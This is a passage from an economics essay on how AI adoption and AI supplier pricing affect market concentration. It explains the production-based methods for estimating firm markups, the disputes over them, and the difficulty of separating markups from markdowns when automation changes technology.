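The evidence for ordinary industries is less worrying, though still limited. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD study of company-level data published in July, found no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted non-generative AI. Markups grew faster at firms that patented AI inventions, especially in information and communication technology, where AI is often the product. Large companies also frequently bought AI startups.

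This suggests developing AI is more closely connected to market power than using it. But the patent result is a correlation, and firms whose markups are already rising have more money to spend on research. The study's evidence about which firms could benefit from generative AI was only descriptive. It pointed to opportunities for smaller firms, but also advantages for firms that were already more capable.

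*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco working paper, predicts that concentration first rises and then falls as AI spreads. In its model, adopting AI has a fixed cost, so large firms adopt it first.

In a hypothetical industry, one firm sells $40 million a year and six sell $10 million each. AI costs $1 million to install and saves a firm an amount equal to 5% of its sales. The large firm would save $2 million, so it adopts AI. A small firm would save only $500,000, so it doesn't. The large firm can now cut its prices, and it takes $2 million of sales from each competitor. The industry's HHI rises from 2,200 to about 3,090. Later, AI improves until it saves 15% of sales. A firm with $8 million of sales would now save $1.2 million, so all six small firms adopt it. If they win back the sales they lost, the HHI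 returns to 2,200.

In the model by Firooz and colleagues, cheaper AI raises concentration by helping the firms that already use it, and lowers concentration by leading smaller firms to adopt it. The second effect outweighs the first once about 15% of firms use AI. A Census Bureau survey found that about 18% of US businesses were using AI around the start of 2026, so Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall from then on.

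The 15% turning point is only approximate. The version of the model that best fits recent data has an adoption rate of 15.2%, almost exactly at the peak, but other surveys the paper cites put adoption at 70% or more. The country could be at the turning point or well past it, depending on which survey is right.

Firooz and colleagues also compared industries, using job advertisements that ask for AI skills as a sign of adoption. Between 2010 and 2018, industries where AI hiring grew faster also became more concentrated. Each additional standard deviation of growth in AI hiring was associated with a rise of about 8 percentage points in the leading firm's share of sales. Between 2019 and 2025, the relationship almost disappeared. This pattern fits the model, but the sales data cover only publicly listed companies, which leaves out most of the small firms whose adoption the model predicts will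 reduce concentration.

Unlike concentration, markups rose faster in industries with more AI hiring in both periods. In the model, this happens when adoption spreads because AI becomes cheaper or better. Firms that use AI have lower costs but don't pass all the savings on to customers, so markups can keep rising after concentration starts to fall. If adoption spreads because AI becomes easier to install, markups eventually fall too.

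A warning based only on the concentration of AI use could trigger while a few large firms were experimenting with AI and stop once most firms were using it, when many more firms would be able to replace workers. Publishing concentration alongside adoption rates for small and large firms would help readers tell whether a fall in concentration came from small firms catching up.

The model also assumes that new AI suppliers can enter the market freely and that none is dominant. It is little help in predicting what happens to the firms that use AI if one supplier gains control of a technology they all need.

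### How an AI supplier's prices affect displaced workers

The main model in Athey and Scott Morton's *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025) is of a country that buys AI from a foreign monopolist. Firms in one sector adopt AI and stop employing less-skilled workers, who have to look for jobs in the rest of the economy. More people compete for those jobs, so their wages fall.

In a standard trade model, a higher price for the technology would help these workers, because firms would go back to hiring them. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a firm either uses AI or it doesn't. As long as AI remains cheaper than the old method, the monopolist can raise its price without any displaced worker getting a job back. The higher price only makes the sector's products more expensive. They call this a "double harm".

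Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week and spends all of it, including $100 on ten services at $10 each. AI reduces the price of each service to $3, but the worker loses the job and finds another that pays $800 a week. The same purchases now cost $930, so the worker is $130 short. The AI supplier then raises its price, and each service goes up to $8. The purchases now cost $980, and the worker is $180 short.

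A monopoly AI supplier can't raise its price without limit, because once displaced workers accept lower wages, production without AI becomes cheaper, and firms would return to it if AI cost more. Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist typically charges up to this limit. It can charge firms for each use of the AI and add a fixed access fee, which discourages new firms from entering the sector. A regulator that caps only one of these charges gives the monopolist a reason to increase the other.

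The assumption of a foreign supplier matters because payments for AI then leave the country and reduce national income. This assumption fits most countries better than it fits the United States. Athey and Scott Morton argue that it can also be a useful approximation when a domestic supplier's profits don't circulate widely. In a country that imports AI, this kind of market power wouldn't increase the domestic profit share, since the profits would appear in another country's accounts.

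Falling prices for AI models suggest that developers don't currently have this much power. However, the OECD's index measures the price per token, and AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. If the price per token falls by 80% but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. A better indicator would track what businesses pay, including access fees, to complete a fixed set of tasks, and compare it with the cost of having people do the same work.

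## Estimating markups from company accounts

The markup is the ratio of price to marginal cost, so it measures a seller's power over prices more directly than concentration does. The price of an AI service alone doesn't show whether the seller has market power. If the price of a task falls from $10 to $2 while the cost of running one more task falls from $8 to $1, customers pay much less, but the markup rises from 1.25 to 2.

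Marginal cost doesn't appear in company accounts, so economists have to infer it. In the best-known US estimate, the average markup rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. The implications are hard to believe if this estimate is taken to describe the whole economy.

### Two ways to infer marginal cost

Accounts show what a company spent in a year, but not its marginal cost, which is what it would have spent to make one more unit. Dividing total spending by the number of units gives average cost, which equals marginal cost only in special cases, such as when a firm has no fixed costs and every unit costs the same to make. Marginal cost can also include what Syverson (2024), in *Markups and Markdowns*, calls shadow costs, which involve no payment. For example, if all of a cloud company's chips are in use, serving one more customer means turning another away, and the accounts don't record that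 loss.

The demand approach infers marginal cost from how customers respond to prices. A firm that maximizes profit raises its price until the extra revenue from customers who stay no longer makes up for those who leave. For a firm with one product, this implies:

markup = demand elasticity / (demand elasticity − 1)

The demand elasticity is the percentage of unit sales the firm loses when it raises its price by 1%. If it loses 6%, the markup is 6/5, or 1.2. If it loses only 3%, the markup is 1.5.

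Economists have used this approach to study cars, breakfast cereal and beer. It requires detailed data on prices and quantities, a model of what buyers want, and an assumption about how the firms compete. Nobody has such data for most industries over several decades. The formula also fails for an AI developer that charges too little now to win customers it can charge more later.

The production approach infers marginal cost from how a firm buys its inputs. It assumes that the firm produces its output as cheaply as it can, which is plausible even for a firm selling at a loss to gain customers. The approach doesn't require a model of demand or competition, so economists can apply it to thousands of firms. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by the economist Robert Hall in the 1980s.

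### From a wage bill to a markup

Suppose a bakery employs bakers for 3,000 hours a year at $20 an hour and sells 80,000 loaves at $3 each. One more hour of work would add 8 loaves. An extra loaf therefore costs $20/8, or $2.50, and the markup is $3/$2.50, or 1.2.

The bakery would find the same marginal cost for any other input it can freely adjust. If it could get an extra loaf for $2 by using more gas, it would buy more gas and fewer hours of work until the two costs were equal. For each such input:

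input price = marginal cost × output added by the last unit of the input

For the bakers, this is $20 = $2.50 × 8. Economists rarely know how much the last hour of work added at a particular firm, so they rewrite the equation in terms they can estimate. They multiply both sides by the quantity of the input and divide by the firm's sales. The left side becomes the input's revenue share, the fraction of sales that the firm spends on it. The right side becomes the input's output elasticity (the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in the input) divided by the markup. Rearranging gives:

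markup = output elasticity / revenue share

The bakery pays $60,000 in wages out of $240,000 in sales, a revenue share of 0.25. Raising hours by 1%, or 30 hours, would add 240 loaves, which is 0.3% of output, so the output elasticity is 0.30. The markup is 0.30/0.25 = 1.2, as before.

If the bakery had to sell at marginal cost, its bakers would receive 30% of sales instead of 25%. The formula attributes all of this gap to power over the price of bread. If the bakery could also pay workers less than they add to revenue (a markdown), the formula would count that as part of the markup.

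### The recipe

To estimate an average markup for many firms, an economist follows four steps:

1. Choose an input that firms can adjust freely within a year, such as materials. Buildings and most machines don't qualify.
2. Divide each firm's spending on that input by its sales to get the revenue share.
3. Estimate the input's output elasticity.
4. Divide the elasticity by each firm's revenue share, and average the resulting markups across firms.

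Even choosing the input can be difficult. Computing power is often an AI developer's largest expense, but a developer that has committed to buying it for several years can't freely adjust how much it buys.

Estimating the elasticity is harder. Economists compare the inputs and output of many firms over time, and they have to include every important input. Firms with more machines usually also employ more people, so if economists left out machines, they would attribute some of the machines' output to workers. Well-run firms cause a similar problem, because they get more out of the same inputs and also tend to buy more of them.

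Accounts also usually give sales in dollars instead of quantities. If the bakery makes 0.3% more bread and faces a demand elasticity of 6, it has to cut its price by 0.05% to sell the extra loaves, so its revenue rises by only 0.25%. An economist who mistook this 0.25 for the output elasticity would calculate a markup of 0.25/0.25, or 1. Syverson explains that for a profit-maximizing firm this mistake always gives a markup of 1, however much market power the firm has.

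Fernald and colleagues describe the estimated markup as a residual, because it absorbs any error in the other two numbers. For example, if automation made workers less important to production but an economist kept using the old elasticity, the smaller wage bill would look like market power.

### Markups at US listed companies

*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) applied the production approach to publicly listed US companies from 1955 to 2016. In 2000, these companies employed 29% of private-sector workers. Because few of them report their total wage bill, the paper used cost of goods sold as the input. This accounting item combines materials, energy and the labor used directly in production. The paper estimated a separate elasticity for each broad sector and year.

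The average markup reached 1.34 in the 1960s, fell to 1.21 in 1980 and then rose to 1.61 in 2016. The elasticities hardly changed, so the increase came from a fall in cost of goods sold relative to sales. At a firm with an elasticity of 0.85, roughly the average, cost of goods sold takes 70 cents of each dollar of sales when the markup is 1.21 and 53 cents when it is 1.61. In a later survey, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, De Loecker and Eeckhout again attribute rising markups largely to this falling cost share and to sales moving between firms. However, in a comment on *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) show that the 2020 paper's results depend on leaving out 27% of the available observations.

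Most firms in the 2020 study didn't raise their markups. The median stayed about the same, while the markup at the 90th percentile rose from 1.5 to 2.5. About two-thirds of the increase in the average came from sales moving toward firms with high markups, much as the superstar account of the labor share predicts. This happened mostly within industries, so the growth of the technology sector can't explain it.

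A warning system that tracked only the median markup would have missed the change. Tracking only the average would have detected it, but could have given the impression that companies in general were charging more.

### How weighting changes the average

De Loecker and colleagues weighted each firm's markup by its sales. Other economists weight by costs, and the choice greatly changes the average markup. The table shows two firms whose markup is sales divided by variable costs.

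| | Firm A: sales, costs, markup | Firm B: sales, costs, markup | Sales-weighted average | Cost-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical firms | $120, $80, 1.5 | $120, $80, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Markups diverge | $120, $100, 1.2 | $120, $60, 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Customers move to firm B | $60, $50, 1.2 | $180, $90, 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.71 |

When the markups diverge, the sales-weighted average rises even though the two firms' combined sales and combined costs stay the same. A firm with a high markup has high sales relative to its costs, so weighting by sales gives it more influence. When customers move to firm B, both averages rise although neither firm changes its markup.

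The same thing happens in the real data. When De Loecker and colleagues weighted by cost of goods sold, the average markup rose by only about half as much, from roughly 1.15 in 1980 to 1.35 in 2016. They prefer sales weights because these capture the shift of business toward high-markup firms.

The cost-weighted average is more closely connected to the labor share. In both of the table's first two rows, the firms pay $160 for their inputs, and only the cost-weighted average stays the same. It is also closer to what economists need to estimate how much markups harm the whole economy. *How Costly Are Markups?* (Edmond, Midrigan and Xu, 2023) finds that part of this harm comes from an aggregate markup that acts like a uniform tax on output.

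An agency could publish both averages to help judge who is gaining economic power. If the sales-weighted average rose much faster, that would suggest high markups were becoming concentrated in a few successful firms.

### Markups that only cover fixed costs

A high markup doesn't necessarily mean a high profit. Suppose an AI developer spends $900 million a year on training models and sells a billion tasks a year at $1 each. Running one more task costs 10 cents, so the markup is 10. But running all the tasks costs $100 million, so total costs are $1 billion, the same as revenue, and the developer makes no profit. If it had to sell at marginal cost, it would lose $900 million a year.

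The general relationship is:

returns to scale / markup = 1 − profit share of revenue

Here, returns to scale means average cost divided by marginal cost. It is above 1 when producing more would lower the average cost. The AI developer's average cost is $1 and its marginal cost is 10 cents, so its returns to scale are 10. Dividing this by the markup of 10 gives 1, so the profit share is zero.

If the developer sold two billion tasks at the same price, its average cost would fall to 55 cents and its returns to scale to 5.5. The markup would still be 10, but 45% of revenue would be profit. A developer that is barely covering its training costs can therefore have the same markup as one that is extremely profitable.

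Basu (2019), in *Are Price-Cost Markups Rising in the United States?*, nevertheless considers the markup generally a better measure of market power than the profit rate. A price above marginal cost turns away some customers who would have paid more than it costs to serve them, even if the firm makes no profit. The two figures complement each other in a warning system because the markup indicates how much room a firm has to set its price, while the profit rate indicates how much money is left for its owners.

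In the data that De Loecker and colleagues used, overhead costs such as administration, advertising and research rose from 15% of total costs in 1980 to 21% in 2016, so part of the increase in markups paid for overhead. But the average profit rate also rose, from about 1% of sales to 8%, and the firms with the highest overhead earned the highest profits. This suggests that those firms were charging more than they needed to cover their overhead.

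This is reasonable evidence that market power increased, but the profit rate depends on an estimated cost of capital, so it has the same weaknesses as the profit share in the national accounts. Some firms may also have paid heavy development costs before they were listed, which would make their later profits look too high. The 7-point rise in profit is also much smaller than the 40-point rise in the markup.

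### What a markup of 1.6 implies for the whole economy

Basu checked whether the average markup in an earlier draft of the 2020 study could describe the typical firm. The draft estimated returns to scale at about 1.05 in 2016. With a markup of 1.61, the formula gives a profit share of 1 − 1.05/1.61, or 35% of sales. Total sales in the economy are about twice GDP, because firms sell to each other, so profit would be about 70% of GDP. Workers receive almost 60% of GDP, so the two shares would add up to more than 100%, which is impossible.

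De Loecker and colleagues replied in the published version that this kind of calculation leaves out overhead and treats the economy as one average firm. They recalculated the profit rate with and without each simplification.

| Calculation | Profit rate, 1980 | Profit rate, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| One average firm, no fixed costs | 17% | 38% |
| One average firm, with fixed costs | 4% | 20% |
| Separate firms, no fixed costs | 14% | 24% |
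| Separate firms, with fixed costs | 0% | 5% |

The last row is close to the profit rates they measured directly. This answers the objection that their markups require impossible profits, but it is weak evidence that the markups are right. For each firm, the elasticity divided by the markup equals the cost share in its accounts, whatever elasticity is used, so an economist who used far too high an elasticity would overestimate the markup and still get the same profit rate.

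Basu also converts the markup on sales into a markup on value added, which is the version that matters for GDP. Suppose a firm has sales of $100 and spends $50 on inputs from other firms. If its markup is 1.6, the marginal cost of what it sells is $100/1.6, or $62.50. The bought-in inputs account for $50 of this, which leaves $12.50 for the firm's own labor and capital. Its value added is $50, so the markup on value added is $50/$12.50, or 4. In general:

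markup on value added = markup × (1 − input share) / (1 − markup × input share)

The input share is the fraction of revenue spent on inputs from other firms, about half for the US economy. The markup on value added is higher than the markup on sales because the prices of those inputs already include the suppliers' markups. As the markup on sales rises, the markup on value added rises more than proportionally.

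| Markup on sales | Markup on value added |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1.21 | 1.5 |
| 1.35 | 2.1 |
| 1.6 | 4.0 |

Economists who model the whole economy typically use markups between 1.1 and 1.4. A value-added markup of 4 would require enormous profits, enormous returns to scale, or some of both. Profits that large would leave too little income for workers. With no pure profit, returns to scale would have to be 4, so a 1% increase in labor and capital would raise output by 4%. In 2015, labor and capital in US private nonfarm business grew by 2.7%, which would have raised output by 10.8%. Output actually grew by 3.5%, so technology would have had to get about 7% worse that year.

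The labor share provides another check on these estimates. Basu calculates that, if labor's output elasticity stayed the same, a rise in markups of only about 7% would explain the whole fall in the labor share since 1980, after correcting for self-employment income. The estimate for listed companies rose by 33%. The timing doesn't fit well either, because most of that increase came in the 1980s and 1990s, while the labor share fell mainly after 2000. Among the few listed companies that report their wage bills, De Loecker and colleagues found that a 10% higher markup went with a labor share only 2% to 2.4% lower, but the markup formula implies a difference of about 9% if elasticities are equal. Some of the variation in estimated markups may therefore come from differences in technology or measurement errors.

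Basu's calculations are a strong argument against treating 1.61 as the typical American markup, but much weaker evidence against the finding that a small group of large companies now charges far more than marginal cost. The value-added markup of 4 assumes that all firms are alike and use bought-in inputs in fixed proportion to output. It falls to 2.1 if the cost-weighted average of about 1.35 is used instead of 1.61, which is still high but no longer absurd.

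Anyone who uses markups as an indicator can run the same checks on each new estimate. If an estimate implies more profit than is consistent with the national accounts, they should investigate the elasticities and cost data behind it before issuing a warning.

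## Why markup estimates disagree

The elasticities and cost data behind a markup estimate are never exactly right, and with the production approach, every error in them becomes part of the estimated markup. Fernald and colleagues tested how much this could matter, using the data on listed companies behind the average markup of 1.61. Some firms spend a much larger fraction of their sales on cost of goods sold than others do. These differences can come from technology, which the output elasticities should capture, or from power over prices. In the specification De Loecker and colleagues used, the elasticities account for only about 4% of the variation, so the other 96% counts as differences in markups. In the most flexible specification Fernald and colleagues tried, 89% still counts as differences in markups.

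This split comes largely from the method. The formula uses one elasticity for a whole sector, so it gives two firms different markups whenever their revenue shares differ, even if one firm has automated its production and the other hasn't.

Economists get very different markup estimates, often from the same data, depending on their choices about inputs, costs, technology or the sample. Some find that American markups rose steeply, and others that they barely changed or even fell.

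### The choice of input

Any input that a firm can freely adjust should give the same markup. The economist Devesh Raval tested this with manufacturing census data from five countries, calculating markups once from labor and once from materials. The table shows his results as Fernald and colleagues report them, rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Country and period | Markup based on labor | Markup based on materials |
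|---|---|---|
| United States, 1970–2010 | Up 90% | Down 50% |
| Chile, 1978–1996 | Down 20% | Up 15% |
| Colombia, 1978–1996 | Down 30% | Up 10% |
| India, 1998–2014 | Down 40% | No change |
| Indonesia, 1991–2000 | Down 10% | Up 5% |

Neither American figure is a believable measure of market power. If the average markup had started at 1.3, it would have been about 2.5 in 2010 by the labor-based estimate and 0.65 by the materials-based estimate. A markup of 0.65 would mean that manufacturers were selling far below marginal cost. In all five countries, firms with high markups on one measure tended to have low markups on the other.

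Splitting materials into smaller categories doesn't make the estimates agree. In Colombia, markups based on energy fell by 70%, while those based on other materials rose by 20%. The choice of input also affects comparisons between firms. Ulrich Doraszelski and Jordi Jaumandreu found higher markups for Spanish exporters than for other firms when they used labor as the input, but lower markups when they used materials.

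Many economists prefer materials because a factory can order less steel more easily than it can dismiss workers. Foster, Haltiwanger and Tuttle (2026), in *Rising Markups or Changing Technology?*, also prefer materials, arguing that hiring and firing are too costly for labor to count as freely adjustable even over a year. But materials can also be slow to adjust, because of delivery times and long-term relationships with suppliers. Fernald and colleagues recommend choosing the input to suit each setting, such as energy in an industry that buys it at daily market prices, or temporary workers whose wages follow current conditions. This seems sensible for studying one industry, but an agency that wants a single national series can't easily do it.

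### The choice of costs

Economists who study listed companies also have to choose which accounting categories to use. Cost of goods sold leaves out selling, general and administrative expenses (overhead), such as marketing, executive pay and research.

James Traina calculated markups with and without overhead. The average markup rose from 1.19 in 1950 to 1.45 in 2016 when he counted only the cost of goods sold, but only from 1.15 to 1.17 when he counted all operating expenses, which include overhead.

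Fernald and colleagues illustrate the effect with a hypothetical firm that has sales of $100 million, cost of goods sold of $70 million, overhead of $20 million and an output elasticity of 1. Its markup is 1/0.70, or 1.43, if only cost of goods sold counts, and 1/0.90, or 1.11, if overhead counts too.

De Loecker and colleagues defend the narrower category by arguing that accounting rules already require companies to separate production costs from overhead. Traina counters with evidence that overhead changes fairly smoothly within firms, as routine expenses would, rather than in the occasional large jumps expected of fixed costs. Overhead has also become a larger part of operating expenses. If overhead contributes to output, leaving it out makes the estimated elasticity of the remaining inputs too high, and the error grows as overhead does.

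However, including overhead doesn't always eliminate the increase. When De Loecker and colleagues treated it as a separate, fixed input, the average markup still rose from 0.98 in 1980 to 1.32 in 2016. Traina's flat result therefore depends on treating overhead as a cost that firms adjust along with production. Some overhead, such as sales commissions, clearly does vary with production, but other overhead, such as research on a product that doesn't exist yet, doesn't. The true trend probably lies between the two estimates, but the accounts don't contain enough detail to determine where.

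### The choice of technology

The output elasticity of an input should differ between a chip factory and a furniture maker, but the economist decides how much the estimates can differ. The simplest production formula, Cobb-Douglas, gives all firms in a group the same elasticity. A more flexible formula, the translog, lets each firm's elasticity depend on its mix of inputs. With either formula, the economist also chooses how broad the groups are.

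Foster and colleagues compared these choices using records of about 55,000 US manufacturing plants a year, with materials as the input. They first grouped the plants as broadly as De Loecker and colleagues had, with three groups for all of manufacturing, and then by narrower industries that separate, for example, semiconductors from computers.

| Formula | Groups | Change in markup, 1977–2007 | Change in markup, 1977–2012 |
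|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | Broad | +24% | +8% |
| Cobb-Douglas | Narrow | +6% | −4% |
| Translog | Broad | +36% | +23% |
| Translog | Narrow | −10% | −12% |

The broad translog version also keeps the formula's parameters constant over time. Every row uses the same plant revenue shares, so the results differ only because each version divides those shares differently between technology and markups.

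Foster and colleagues argue that their narrow groups contain enough plants for reliable estimates. Their narrow Cobb-Douglas groups contain about 2,700 plants on average, three times as many as the roughly 900 firms in each of De Loecker and colleagues' groups. They also found that the gap between the broad and narrow translog estimates was larger at plants with more capital and more computer investment per worker, which random error wouldn't explain. Between 1977 and 2012 the gap widened by about 0.41. Rising capital per worker can account for about 43% of that. Adding computer investment, the parent company's activities outside manufacturing, and its size relative to the industry brings the total to at most 73%. This accounting exercise doesn't prove that new technology caused the gap, but it is good evidence that some of the apparent market power in broad-group estimates reflects changes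 in technology.

The economist Mert Demirer reached a similar result by changing the formula to allow for labor-augmenting technology, which makes each hour of work more productive and affects labor differently from other inputs. The estimated average markup in US manufacturing rose from 1.30 in 1961 to 1.50 in 2018 with a standard Cobb-Douglas formula, but only from 1.25 to 1.30 with his change.

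Letting elasticities vary more doesn't necessarily improve a markup estimate. If they could vary without limit, they could explain every firm's revenue share and leave no differences for markups to explain. A finding of flat markups can therefore depend on assumptions as much as a finding of rising ones. It is also hard to test whether technology is labor-augmenting. Foster and colleagues make a stronger case than flexibility alone would, because they connect the differences they find to investment that the Census Bureau recorded separately. But their data end in 2014 and cover only manufacturing, which now produces about 12% of private-sector value added, so they can't show what happened in software or finance.

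An older version of the production approach avoids choosing a formula by comparing yearly growth in output with yearly growth in inputs. Most such estimates use industry data and put prices only 3% to 6% above marginal cost. They usually assume that markups stay constant over time, so they are better evidence about the level of markups than about the trend.

### The replication dispute

The choice of sample led to the sharpest dispute. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu found that the code for the 2020 study drops a company's record for any year with missing capital or overhead data. The article doesn't mention these two restrictions, which together remove 27.4% of the records. Only the overhead restriction changes the results, although the main markup calculation doesn't use overhead.

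US accounting rules don't require companies to report overhead as a separate item. Ford, Citigroup, Delta and UPS are among the large companies that haven't done so consistently. Companies that leave it out tend to have higher costs relative to sales, and therefore lower measured markups. This difference grew over time, so excluding these companies from the sample raised the average markup more in later years.

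With the missing records restored, the average markup rises more slowly until 2008 and then jumps, reaching about the same level in 2016 as in the original study. Almost all of that increase comes from finance and insurance, where the accounts are misleading. The database counts the interest a lender receives as sales, but usually doesn't include the interest the lender pays in cost of goods sold. The estimated markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, for example, rises from 2.7 in 2011 to 21.3 in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average rises only from slightly under 1.30 around 1985 to about 1.35 in 2016.

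De Loecker and colleagues replied in October 2025. According to their abstract, reprinted by the Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2025) in *市場支配力の増加とそれがマクロ経済において持つ意味*, a few small drug companies with large costs and almost no sales distort the full sample. These companies share a broad group with many other manufacturers, so they can distort the elasticity for the whole group. De Loecker and colleagues maintain that their original results hold under different sample restrictions.

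In their rejoinder, Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu removed the entire drug industry and got almost the same results as with the full sample. They say the reply gets a different answer because it removes only the drug companies with low markups and keeps those with very high ones.

The rejoinder is more persuasive on this point, because removing a whole industry doesn't require anyone to decide which companies are outliers. It is also hard to justify excluding Ford over a missing number that the calculation doesn't need. But the full sample also restores nearly all of the utilities, whose prices regulators often control, so part of the flatter average may reflect regulation rather than competition.

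Some of the original findings hold in the full sample excluding finance. Sales still move toward firms with high markups, and the highest markups still rise, though only about half as much. But the average markup within existing firms falls, whereas De Loecker and colleagues found that it rose. When weighted by costs instead of sales, the average markup rises little or not at all. The evidence that companies in general gained power over prices is therefore weak. There is considerably stronger evidence that business shifted toward a group of high-markup companies, which matters more for judging whether economic power is becoming concentrated.

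### What economists can learn from revenue data

All of these estimates have a deeper problem, because company accounts record sales in dollars instead of physical output. If an economist uses revenue in place of output:

estimated elasticity = output elasticity / markup

If a markup is estimated by dividing an input's revenue elasticity, instead of its output elasticity, by its share of revenue, the answer is always 1 when firms can freely adjust the input. This is because the revenue elasticity and the revenue share both equal the output elasticity divided by the markup. Steve Bond, Arshia Hashemi, Greg Kaplan and Piotr Zoch drew attention to this result in 2021, and Kasahara and Sugita (2020) derive it in a few lines in *Nonparametric Identification of Production Function, Total Factor Productivity, and Markup*.

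Published markups aren't all equal to 1, partly because economists don't estimate a separate elasticity for each firm. Kasahara and Sugita note that estimates can still contain some information about true markups when the estimated relationship between revenue and inputs is slightly wrong.

For example, suppose two bakeries both have a true output elasticity of 0.30 for labor. One has a markup of 1.2 and spends 25% of its revenue on wages, and the other has a markup of 1.5 and spends 20%. Their revenue elasticities are also 0.25 and 0.20. An economist who estimates one revenue elasticity for both might get the average, 0.225, and calculate markups of 0.9 and 1.125. Both are too low, but the second is still 25% higher than the first, as it is with the true markups.

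The trend in markups is harder to estimate than the ranking. If both bakeries' markups rise by 10%, their wage shares of revenue and their revenue elasticities fall in the same proportion. An economist who re-estimates the elasticity finds no change in markups. One who keeps using the old elasticity finds a 10% increase, which is correct in this case, but would also find an increase if automation had lowered the wage shares. Revenue data alone can't show which economist is right.

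Maarten De Ridder, Basile Grassi and Giovanni Morzenti found that, in simulated data, markups estimated from revenue had a correlation of 0.93 with the true ones. Foster and colleagues find this work reassuring because it suggests that the bias from using revenue mostly affects the level of markups. But as Fernald and colleagues point out, in real data on French manufacturers, the correlation between markups estimated from revenue and from physical quantities was only 0.3. The simulations assume a particular kind of competition, so the French result deserves more weight.

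*On the Non-Identification of Revenue Production Functions* (Van Dijcke, 2024) proves that, under the usual assumptions, researchers can't recover the production function from revenue data when firms charge different prices. Assumptions about customer demand are the only common remedy that can solve this problem.

Chow, Kasahara and Sugita (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Production Function and Consumer Demand Function*, describe their newer result as overturning the view that economists can't recover markups from revenue data. It doesn't contradict Van Dijcke, because it relies on assumptions about demand. They don't need to specify the shape of the demand curve, but they do assume that:

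- No firm is large enough to affect the market as a whole, so firms don't react to particular rivals.
- Firms face the same demand curve, apart from observable differences and a temporary shock.
- Each firm chooses its materials after seeing current conditions and can't influence their price.

Under these assumptions, the method recovers firms' markups only up to an unknown multiplicative factor shared by all firms. It could show that one firm's markup is 25% higher than another's, but not whether the two markups are 1.2 and 1.5 or 1.6 and 2.0. Recovering the levels requires a further assumption about returns to scale. A warning system would also need that assumption to measure a trend, because the method works on one year at a time and the unknown factor could change from year to year.

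The method is an advance for industries with many small firms. Chow and colleagues applied it to the three largest manufacturing industries in Chile and estimated that market power cost 3% to 6% of industry revenue in 1996. But the method's first assumption poorly describes the market for the most advanced AI models, where a handful of developers watch one another's prices closely.

### Employer power and hiring costs

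The markup formula also assumes that firms can hire as many workers as they want at the going wage. Suppose a bakery employs ten bakers at $20 an hour and has to offer $21 to attract an eleventh. If it raises everyone's pay to $21, the eleventh baker costs it $31 an hour, which is $21 for the new baker and $1 more for each of the other ten. The bakery won't hire the eleventh baker unless that baker adds at least $31 an hour to revenue, even though the wage is $21.

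A firm's markdown is the extra revenue a worker brings in divided by the worker's wage. An economist who calculates a bakery's markup from its wage bill gets the markup multiplied by the markdown. If the bakery has no power over the price of flour, an estimate based on materials can help separate the two. For example, with a labor-based estimate of 1.5 and a materials-based estimate of 1.2, the markdown is 1.5/1.2, or 1.25, so the workers receive 80 cents of each extra dollar they bring in.

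Chen Yeh, Claudia Macaluso and Brad Hershbein applied this reasoning to US manufacturing in *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (2022). They found an average markdown of 1.53, meaning workers received about 65 cents of each extra dollar they generated. For manufacturing as a whole, the markdown fell between the late 1970s and the early 2000s and has risen sharply since. In about 11% of their observations, workers appear to have earned more than they added, which could be partly statistical noise.

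The markdown is arguably closer to the concerns of gradual disempowerment than the markup, because it measures workers' bargaining power with their employer. Its rise since the early 2000s also fits the timing of the fall in the labor share better than the rise in markups at listed companies does. But the markdown depends on two estimated elasticities instead of one, and an error in either can distort it.

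The cost of hiring and firing creates a similar gap. If a bakery's sales rise by 20% and it waits a year before hiring anyone, its wage share drops from 25% to 20.8%. With an elasticity of 0.30, its measured markup rises from 1.2 to 1.44, even if its true markup hasn't changed. Russell Cooper, John Haltiwanger and Jonathan Willis found that such costs are substantial in US manufacturing and have been rising. Treating labor as freely adjustable made markups appear to diverge across firms even when true markups didn't vary.

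If these delays are temporary, averaging over several years removes much of the error. This would help when companies have postponed hiring until they know what AI can do, but it would also make any warning come later.

### Why AI aggravates the problem

The production approach works best when technology changes slowly, because then an elasticity estimated from past data is still roughly right. AI could change labor's elasticity within a few years. Suppose automation reduces a bakery's wage bill from 25% of revenue to 20%. An economist who keeps the elasticity at 0.30 will calculate that the markup rose from 1.2 (0.30/0.25) to 1.5 (0.30/0.20). But if the bakery now depends less on its workers and the true elasticity has fallen to 0.24, the markup is still 1.2 (0.24/0.20) and the bakery has gained no market power.

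Using a second input helps only in some cases. Suppose the bakery initially spends 40% of its revenue on materials and other purchases, with an elasticity of 0.48. The table shows four changes that could each reduce the wage share to 20%, and what an economist would find by still using both old elasticities.

| What happened | Wage share | Materials share | Labor-based markup | Materials-based markup |
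|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25% | 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Automation with the bakery's own machines | 20% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Automation with a bought-in AI service | 20% | 45% | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| More power over wages | 20% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| More power over bread prices | 20% | 32% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Only a firm's power over its selling prices raises its labor-based and materials-based markup estimates equally. If the labor-based estimate rises while the materials-based estimate falls, as in Raval's American data, the firm has probably replaced some of its own workers with purchases from other companies.

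However, the figures for automation with the bakery's own machines and for greater power over wages are identical, so the method for measuring markdowns would give a markdown of 1.25 in both cases. A translog formula reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if the technology itself changes. A wave of automation could therefore look like a sudden increase in employers' power over wages, though the two need very different remedies. Stronger unions or a ban on non-compete agreements can help workers whose employers underpay them, but would do much less for workers whose employers no longer need them.

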